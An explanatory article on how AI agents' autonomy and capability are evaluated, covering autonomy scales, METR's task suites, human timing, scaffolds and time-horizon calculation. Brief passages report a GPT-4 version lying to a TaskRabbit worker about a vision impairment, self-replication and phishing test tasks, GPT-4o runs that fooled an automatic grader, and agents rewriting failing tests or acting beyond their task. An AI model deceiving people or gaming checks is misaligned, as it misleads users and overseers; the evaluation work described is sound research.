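# Evaluating the autonomy of AI agents on long, multi-step tasks

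## What autonomy means and what an evaluator has to decide first

Autonomy evaluation measures how much work an AI agent can do, and does do, without a person directing it. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can run commands, edit files or send messages, and that carries on through many steps before it stops. AI developers test their own agents. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test agents, as do nonprofits such as METR, which specialises in this kind of testing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safety measures according to what their models can do, so the results inform those choices.

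People use "autonomy" to mean several different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. An evaluator has to distinguish them before running any tests.

### An agent repairing a fault

Suppose a website's login page lets in anyone who leaves the password box empty. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a fault of this kind as a sample test task. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so the most it can do is suggest a repair for a person to make.

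An engineer builds an agent by wrapping the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions (Anthropic's guide also calls this an "agent harness"). The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening the file that handles logins. The scaffold carries out the action and sends back the file's contents, which the model uses to choose its next action, editing a line. The scaffold then runs the program's tests, and one fails because the program now rejects an empty password but still accepts a request with no password field. The model edits the code again, the tests pass, and the model ends the run with a message that the fault is gone.

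From here on, an agent is a model placed in such a loop, choosing actions, using tools and seeing the results until it stops. The field has no agreed definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 agent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and deliberately declined to pick one. This definition is enough for testing, and two practical points follow from it.

An agent's closing message doesn't prove that it completed the task. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. A travel agent's transcript may end by confirming a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. To check the outcome for the login page, the evaluator has to try logging in without a password. Any score also reflects the model and the scaffold together. If the scaffold never returned the test results, the same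 model might well stop after the first, incomplete edit.

### Capability, granted autonomy and behaviour

Capability is what the agent can finish alone. To measure it, the evaluator copies the website into a sealed environment, gives the agent the request with nobody available to answer questions, and counts how many repeated runs end with the fault fixed. Kwa and colleagues tested agents this way on 170 tasks, including a nine-minute bug fix in the input files of a molecular simulation. They summarized the results as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete the tasks that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

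Granted autonomy is how much a user or organisation lets an agent do without approval. It depends on permission settings, company rules and people's habits, so evaluators can't determine it from the model alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model, the user and the product's design. The company's usage data suggest that people currently allow agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

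Behaviour is what the agent does without being asked. While repairing the login page, it might delete some old administrator accounts it came across, rewrite the failing test so that the test passes, or stop to ask whether another program relies on logging in without a password. Agents with the same success rate can differ in all of these ways. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, where they set out to test ability and not inclination. The distinction also matters in product development. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers who begin by running a standard benchmark, see the overall score move by a few points and have no idea why. They recommend separate behavioural evaluations, which check whether the agent does the particular things a developer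 expects.

Suppose a model can repair the login fault in nine runs out of ten. A bank that requires human approval for every command is using a highly capable agent but granting it very little autonomy. A two-person company grants the same agent much more autonomy by letting it publish changes to its live website overnight. If the agent also tends to tidy up files unrelated to its task, the bank's staff will refuse those edits as they come up, but the two founders won't see them until morning. An agent with little capability can also be granted a lot of autonomy. For example, one that can only use a calculator may process sums all day with nobody watching.

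### Five levels, ranked by what the user does

The calculator agent comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which offers the most widely adopted scale of agent autonomy. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and ranks agents by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can still do |
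|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the plan, take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent leads and contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve or refuse, supply passwords |
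| 5 | Observer | The agent alone | Read the activity log, switch the agent off |

To argue that autonomy is a design choice, they describe five products, one for each level of autonomy, with the same model, tools, computer and request. In each case the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user decides what to read, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. At level 3 the agent drafts a research plan, revises it after the user objects, and keeps checking which literature deserves a closer look. At level 4 the agent shows its plan without inviting comment and comes back only for a login, an access key or approval of the report format it has already picked. At level 5 the agent delivers a finished report. Capability is the same in all five cases, so it can't be what sets the level.

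The argument is sound but limited. Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy, and a level 5 product is clearly of little use if its model fails most of its tasks. The more serious limit is that the level describes the design, while risk also depends on how people and agents behave within it. An approver who has stopped reading the requests will approve anything, and an agent instructed to seek approval before consequential actions has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues raise both problems. They add that a level 4 agent that can earn its own revenue after a single click of approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use levels as a proxy for danger.

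They also sketch a way to measure the level, called assisted evaluation. The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. An agent that reaches the mark counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals and refusals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on down until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by the least user involvement it needed to pass. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects. However, if the evaluator removes the product's approval steps for the first round, a strong model passes unaided and gets a 5 whatever the product's designers intended, and the test has measured capability again. If the evaluator leaves those steps in, the agent stalls without a user's approval, and the result reflects the design.

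Other researchers have used the scale. Staufer and colleagues required at least level 2 for entry to their index. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internal agents by risk, adopts all five levels and traces such scales back to a ten-step one for undersea remote control. But other scales define their levels differently, so a reader who sees "level 3" in a report should check which scale it refers to. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, compares several. In one of them the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent is in charge.

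### Reading the code without running the agent

Developers specify much of an agent's freedom in its scaffold. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring autonomy from the scaffold without running the agent, which costs less than a test run and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during one. They scored applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source agent framework, as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes.

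Two of the attributes concern impact. *Actions* ranges from conversation only, to a preset list of tools, to running any code. *Environment* ranges from tight limits on internet access, memory and computing power, to a container that shields the host machine, to open access to that machine and the internet. The other three concern oversight. They cover whether the sequence of steps is fixed, bounded or endless; whether the agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never; and whether anyone can see what it is doing. A rater can find the answers in specific settings, such as AutoGen's "human_input_mode", which can be ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER. A rater could establish fairly quickly whether the login agent can run arbitrary commands on the live server and whether it waits for anyone first.

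Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight scored in the highest band for actions, and seven in the highest band for running without human input. The raters' overall agreement was decent, at 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on actions was much lower, at 0.30. Cihon and colleagues attribute this to developers who add their own tools or a second framework, which makes the code harder to review. Kappa also tends to drop when nearly every item gets the same score, which may explain part of the difference. The study covered only ten applications on one framework, and Cihon and colleagues present it as a pilot.

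The method's omissions matter more than its sample size. It scores the scaffold but not the model, so a weak model and a strong one in the same scaffold get the same autonomy score. Settings can also mislead. An agent set to ALWAYS may continue by itself after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, and an application can keep a person in conversation with one agent while a dozen sub-agents work unsupervised. A setting for human approval also doesn't distinguish an agent that asks before every mouse click from one that asks only after trying several tools. Reading the code can't show how an agent handles something its developer didn't foresee, or how users respond to the agent, which is why Feng and colleagues accept code inspection only as a preliminary step. Code inspection is best understood as a check on the freedom the developer has built in, since it doesn't measure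 capability and gives only weak evidence of behaviour.

### From self-copying to long tasks

Autonomy testing began with a narrower worry, that a model could keep running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to test for this ability, which METR called autonomous replication. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, given a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. They also set it separate tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a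 particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server.

The versions they tried were ineffective at replication. This was thin evidence about the released product, as the report acknowledged, because the testers had neither the final model nor the ability to train it further for the tasks. In one episode that became famous, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode is more interesting as an example of behaviour than as a measurement of capability, since it was a minor step in a longer task.

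At the end of 2023, Kinniment and colleagues turned the idea into a set of twelve tasks under the name autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-4o, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model scored 0% across 100 trials, although it completed many of the individual sub-steps. A few runs got past the automatic grader. In one, the model started a web server that looked right from outside but skipped the requirement to draw its answers from a language model.

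A score of zero is reassuring, but it shows little about how far an agent is from succeeding. The task suite METR released in 2024 was broader. It aimed to measure the general ability to do professional engineering and research unaided, and it rated each task by the time a human expert would need, up to a week. On this scale, an agent can improve visibly long before it can do anything alarming. The time-horizon work of Kwa and colleagues grew out of the same approach. METR listed the suite's looser link to any particular danger among its weaknesses and said it wanted tasks closer to the steps of concrete threats.

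### What to settle before testing

An evaluator should first identify the decision the result will inform, because it settles most of the other choices. A developer or government office deciding whether a model calls for stronger security needs to know the most the model could do in anyone's hands. The evaluator should therefore test capability, using the best scaffold available and serious effort at elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and budget that bring out the model's best performance. The more serious error in this case is a score that is too low. A hospital deciding whether to let a scheduling agent change appointments without approval needs to know how the finished product behaves with the hospital's own permissions and records, and an inflated score from an idealised set-up could do real harm. An auditor checking whether a company restricts its agents as much as it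 claims can start with settings, code and approval logs, and may not need a benchmark at all.

The choice between testing a model and testing a full product is easy to get wrong because most published evidence about a product concerns the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Even a proper test of the product soon goes out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify an agent's level, with renewal required whenever its tools or environment change, since a new tool can alter when the agent asks for help. At a minimum, the evaluator should record the model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and environment, so that later readers can tell whether the result still applies.

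Finally, the evaluator has to decide what to measure, and sometimes one quantity isn't enough. A manager deciding whether the login agent may publish its repairs unreviewed needs both its success rate on the company's own code and a count of the runs in which it touched anything besides the login page. Averaging the two into one score would hide whichever result ought to stop the launch.

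## Choosing the tasks, timing human experts and running the agent

Evaluators measure an agent's capability by giving it and skilled people the same tasks and comparing the results. METR, which has published its procedure in unusual detail, chooses the tasks, finds out how long each one takes a person, and then runs the agent on all of them. Seemingly minor decisions at any of these stages can change the final number by tens of per cent.

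### What counts as one long task

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results and method, treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, even though one person would need 1,000 hours to solve them all. A manager could give the problems to 1,000 people, or to 1,000 copies of an agent, and have every answer within an hour. Searching a ten-million-word archive for a few sentences is also a short task, because the archive can be divided up in the same way.

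METR wants tasks that are hard to split into small, separate jobs. Its typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault, and the new fault makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An evaluator who strings small jobs together instead can report that an agent does a month's work when it has only shown that it can do an hour's work reliably.

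### What METR's suite contains

METR built its task suite, the fixed set of tasks on which it tests agents, from three collections. The shortest tasks come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 single-step questions that take a person one to thirty seconds. One question is which of the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script. Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA questions to put models as old as GPT-2 on the same scale as modern ones, since the oldest models fail everything that takes a person more than a minute.

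Most of the suite comes from HCAST, a collection of software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take people from a minute to about thirty hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent must write a script to convert data files from one format to another, working out the rules from a few examples. In a harder, eight-hour task, it must speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, which means rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics chip.

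RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The problems are open-ended, and the aim is to get the best result possible in the time. In one problem, the agent gets a language model whose embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent words) have been scrambled, and has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can.

All of these tasks are self-contained, can be done by typing commands, and can be scored by a program. That makes the test easy to repeat, but it also makes the tasks cleaner than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as an unfamiliar situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas they estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks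 of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. This result can't be reliably extrapolated to a task that scores 13, but it shows clearly enough that tidy tasks overstate how well an agent would do on messier work.

In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR pointed out that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, and do so extensively. So to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, an evaluator would have to produce more realistic training material than the AI companies do.

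METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that models are less likely to meet them in training. In March 2026 it checked how much the public tasks affected its time-horizon estimates. Removing them changed the estimate by 5 to 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, from about twelve hours to about seven. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, among the longest in the suite, on which the model had improved sharply over its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem.

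### Making the suite longer

By the end of 2025, the best models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 HCAST tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily score well without doing the work. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

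After the change, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and that of an early GPT-4 version fell by 57%. METR attributes most such shifts to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which happens when an evaluator adds whatever passes quality checks without a fixed selection rule. Anyone building a suite can avoid some of this by specifying, before collecting tasks, what kind of work the suite should represent.

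The larger suite also soon became inadequate. None of its tasks takes a person more than about thirty hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that the suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above sixteen hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with more open-ended work and tasks rated at up to 200 human hours, or five working weeks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Tasks like this avoid the tidiness problem, but people have to judge the answers.

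### Timing the experts

METR hires people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the same tasks as the agent. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Baseliners get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR pays them bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than other baseliners. It records their screens and audio, partly to catch anyone using forbidden AI tools.

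When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean suits these times because they differ by multiples, so half the typical time is as common as double. It also keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. This choice is a convention, and METR estimates that ordinary averages would make its task times about 25% longer.

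METR's decision to leave out failed attempts is harder to defend. Suppose one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six. The recorded length is three hours, even though two of the three people would have needed more than six. METR leaves out failures because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Still, Kwa and colleagues discarded many attempts, keeping 286 of about 460 from HCAST. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for the failures raises models' time horizons by 28 to 47%.

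RE-Bench avoids the difficulty by holding the time fixed, so someone who gets only halfway still contributes a score. Everyone is told to get the best result they can. METR rates each task at eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on it. The method works only for problems where a partial result is meaningful, which rules out most bug fixes.

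Experience with the particular project matters more than any of these conventions. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from METR's own code. The contractors were competent but had never seen the code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A "two-hour task" in METR's suite is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A manager who reads it as two hours of a senior colleague's time will expect far too much of the agent.

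### When nobody has timed the task

For some tasks, METR has no successful human attempt to time, either because it commissioned no attempts or because they all failed. A researcher then estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help, from similar tasks or from the informal runs METR does to check that a task works. Few short tasks rely on estimates, but most long ones do. In the January suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, compared with 6 of 14 in the earlier suite.

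To check how accurate the estimates were, METR compared them with later measurements for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as far as a true length can be established. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 64.

A single measured attempt isn't much better. About 80% of such attempts fall within a factor of three, because people differ so much. If the errors behave as METR's model assumes, the mean of three successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.8 80% of the time. But when an evaluator only has money for three attempts and the suite has many tasks, one attempt at each of three tasks is often better than three attempts at one task, since random errors on separate tasks partly cancel.

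If researchers consistently overestimate how long the long tasks take, the errors won't cancel out. Every strong model will get too high a rating, and collecting more estimates won't reveal the error. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised the concern that a consistent error on the long tasks could also mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. The factor of four doesn't rule out such an error, because METR could calculate it only from tasks that people had completed, which are mostly the shorter ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the guessed times of long tasks as one reason not to take the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

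Estimating how long a task takes also doesn't test whether the task is fair. A person who spends a week on the task will discover a missing file or contradictory instructions that an estimator may miss when reading the description for half an hour.

### What it would cost to measure them

If a suitable expert costs $200 to $350 an hour, one attempt at a 200-hour task costs $40,000 to $70,000. For a suite of 30 such tasks, three attempts at each (90 in total) would cost $3.6 million to $6.3 million.

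That price covers 90 attempts, some of which would fail. If people completed these tasks about 62% of the time, as they did the HCAST tasks, getting 90 usable completion times would take about 145 attempts and cost roughly $6 million to $10 million. The true success rate would probably be lower, since people would have many more chances to get stuck or quit during a five-week task. Staffing would also be hard, because even 90 attempts would take 18,000 hours, about seven times all the human work behind METR's original suite.

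A cheaper design is to estimate how long every long task takes and then pay people to attempt a few of them. The researchers should write down their estimates before anyone starts, so that the results can't influence them. They should also draw the tasks at random, because baseliners left to choose will pick the ones they expect to finish, and those may be the ones with the most accurate estimates. ErnestScribbler points out another possible bias, which is that if stronger baseliners take the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than they are. Only METR's own records could show whether this happened.

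Even if human times were measured perfectly, they wouldn't fully predict which tasks are hard for agents. Kwa and colleagues found a close match, with a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of human time and models' average success. But Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 human minutes, though it climbs steadily outside that range. A model that moves from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although task length rises tenfold in both cases. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it. METR would expect price to follow an engineer's hours, and says it still doesn't know why price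 didn't predict success.

### Running the agent

METR divides its tasks into a small development set and a larger test set. Evaluators use the development set to see how a new model behaves, choose a scaffold for it, and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as commands written in a format the scaffold can't read. The scaffold may be a generic loop or a commercial product such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Evaluators start on the test set only after they finish all the tuning. If they tuned the agent on the test set, the scaffold would be fitted to those tasks and the score would overstate how well the agent performs for users.

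This tuning is the elicitation described earlier. Using the same scaffold for every model keeps conditions equal but favours models that happen to suit it. Choosing a scaffold for each model gets closer to what each can do, though some of the difference between two scores may then reflect how much effort went into tuning for each model. Kwa and colleagues used one simple scaffold for most models but made an exception for two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, which handled tools badly in it. The exception was right for safety decisions, because they depend on the most a model can do.

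Each run also has a limit on time and on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. This check matters because the score doesn't distinguish a run that hit the limit from one in which the agent was stuck. An evaluator should report how many failed runs ended at the limit and, if there are many, raise the limit and run those tasks again.

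METR now runs each task six times, down from about eight in the original study. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Repeated runs are informative for the inconsistent third but almost useless for the others, so beyond a handful of runs the money is better spent on new tasks.

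The runs take about a day in principle, but an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks because the software that manages the runs breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated. Repairs can make comparisons between models unfair. If an evaluator corrects a task after a new model fails it, the new model gets to retry an easier version, while older models' failures on the original still count. The evaluator has to run every model in the comparison on the corrected task or drop the task for all of them. Rerunning models is expensive, and some old ones are no longer available, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the January suite.

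### The same models on two platforms

In January METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, a platform it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. Before switching, it ran five models on the original tasks using both platforms, which came with different scaffolds and prompts. The comparison therefore shows how much an evaluator's setup can affect results when the model and tasks stay the same.

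| Model | Time horizon on Vivaria | Time horizon on Inspect | Significant difference in task scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | Yes, higher on Vivaria |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | No |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | Yes, higher on Vivaria |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | No |

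Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34%, the largest gain, but the change isn't statistically significant, whereas the 17% drop for OpenAI's o3 is. METR used a paired test, which compares each task's score on the two platforms, to check whether the average gap is bigger than chance would produce. o3 did a little better on Vivaria across many tasks. Sonnet 4.5 had no consistent advantage on either platform. Its horizon probably moved because its results differed on a few long tasks, which have a large effect on the estimate.

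METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and performed slightly better with Vivaria's. When it repeated the comparison for three models on the new suite, o3 scored 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect, so the gap had almost disappeared. The setup has a real but small effect, which depends on the tasks in the suite. A difference of 20 or 30% between two models tested by different organisations is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

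### Other suites, other choices

METR's choices work well for comparing models over many years on a scale that non-specialists can understand. Two suites from 2026 give up some of this to meet other goals.

| | METR's January 2026 suite | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 228, mostly software | 46, at a command line | 108, on a computer desktop |
| Length | 1 second to about 30 human hours | Hundreds of agent steps | Median of about 1.6 human hours |
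| Scoring | Pass or fail | Partial credit for subtasks | Full completion and partial credit |
| Limit on each run | Tokens and time | 90 minutes | 150, 300 or 500 steps |
| Best score at publication | Reported as a time horizon | 28.3% (Grok 4.5) | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on tasks from nine fields, including scientific computing, games and the reproduction of published experiments. Many of the tasks start from a deliberately broken project, such as a program meant to find flooded areas in satellite images. The agent can see a few simple checks, but most of the marks depend on hidden checks that run the repaired program on harder inputs, with missing values, renamed fields or rotated images. An agent that writes code only to pass the visible checks therefore scores very little.

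A grading program gives each subtask a score between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. With four equally weighted subtasks and scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, the agent gets 0.9. Li and colleagues require 0.95 for a pass, so an ordinary pass-or-fail test would record only a failure. Such near misses outnumbered passes, with 90 runs scoring between 0.75 and 0.95 and 50 passing.

Partial credit is most useful when a test is very hard. Ten of the 17 models completed no task perfectly, so pass-or-fail scoring would have tied them for last place. Their average scores still differed, and the averages for all 17 models ranged from 0.10 to 0.51. However, somebody has to decide how much each subtask is worth, and that decision affects the ranking. The rankings by average score and by number of passes agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.74.

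The low pass rates partly reflect the test's design. Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were hard for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 90-minute limit lowers scores further. MiniMax M3's runs lasted 90 minutes on average, so practically all of them must have run out of time, and its 6.5% pass rate reflects its speed as much as its ability. The 17 models also included no Claude model, so 28.3% is not a measure of the best that AI can do. Without human times, nobody can convert the result into hours of expert work.

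Running the test, however, is cheap. GPT-5.6-sol cost about $21 per task, or a little under $1,000 for the full suite. At the rates used above, that would pay for less than one day of an expert's time.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) uses everyday office tasks rather than software tasks. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, use an outdated reimbursement website, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and react to a message that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by a language model. The builders run their own copies of 31 websites so that an outside company's redesign can't break the test.

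This covers several things that METR's suite mostly leaves out, such as interruptions, missing information and the judgment to ask. The agents did poorly at these. They missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. An agent that gathers every receipt but never submits the claim may get half the marks, even though the employee isn't reimbursed. The 20.6% is therefore the relevant number for deciding whether to hand over the work, while the partial score is more useful for improving the agent.

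The two suites also show why a time horizon measured on one kind of work doesn't apply to another. METR found that models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. XLANG Lab likewise reports that tasks people find easy are often hard for agents. An agent that does well on eight-hour programming tasks may therefore fail to complete a 90-minute expense claim.

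Scores on desktop tests are especially sensitive to the scaffold. Most of the agents that XLANG Lab tested worked only through the screen, by clicking and typing. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which presents a scaffold for long tasks, also lets its agent run shell commands on the machine, so it can read or change a file without opening the program that displays it. This test is more realistic for a company that would give its agent that access anyway, but it measures a different ability, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be ranked together. The setup also uses one model, qwen3.7-plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of the answers that need judging, so the model may judge its own work leniently.

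*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a newer desktop test, breaks each task into about nine subgoals that the agent must reach in order, and records its progress through them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. The step-by-step record also showed that the model sometimes carried on with unrelated actions after reaching every subgoal, in some cases for more than 50 steps, which a check of the final result would have missed.

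## Calculating a time horizon and reading it correctly

METR records each model's passes and failures on tasks with known human completion times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length, measured by how long the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Most disputes about the metric concern the shape of the curve or its far end, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

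### The formula

Let *t* be the time a skilled person needs for a task. The curve gives the model's probability of success, *p*, as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. Halving the length of the task adds one to the bracket, which multiplies the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by e^b. With a large *b*, a model goes from nearly always passing to nearly always failing over a narrow range of lengths. The logarithms put task length on a scale of doublings, so that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms. This makes its slopes about 1.44 times larger but leaves the curve unchanged.

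For each model, a fitting program finds the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without the weights, a model that was good at one kind of puzzle could gain a lot from a large family of such puzzles. In practice, removing the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

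METR calculates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many data sets drawn at random from the real one. For each data set, METR draws task families with replacement, so some can come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task the same way, and fits *h* and *b* again. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

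This interval shows how much the horizon might change if METR had collected different tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the choice of curve. It also overstates the uncertainty about which of two models is better, because both attempted the same tasks and an easier set would have raised both horizons. An evaluator comparing two models should compare their results task by task rather than check whether their intervals overlap.

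### A worked example

In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, tdo reported that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original suite. Those two numbers determine the whole curve.

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The ratio 137/25 is 5.48, or 2.45 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives a slope, b, of about 0.57.

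An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the 137-minute horizon. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.02, so the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.02), or about 26%. A 99% chance of success means odds of 99 to 1, which requires a task 8.1 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 29 seconds long.

The 29-second figure is not reliable enough to quote as a measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty grader, even a perfect model scores only 99%.

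The 80% horizon also isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR has acknowledged this and says a more flexible curve would be better. It didn't use one because the 80% figure began as a robustness check and because it wanted a method people could easily understand.

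### If the failure rate were constant

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler curve, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success is then p = 0.5^(t/h), where t is the time the task takes a human and h is the agent's 50% horizon. For GPT-5, h is 137 minutes, so its chance of success halves with each additional 137 minutes of work. The curve needs only one number, h, and puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which for GPT-5 is 44 minutes.

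| Human time for the task | Success on METR's logistic curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% | Over 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
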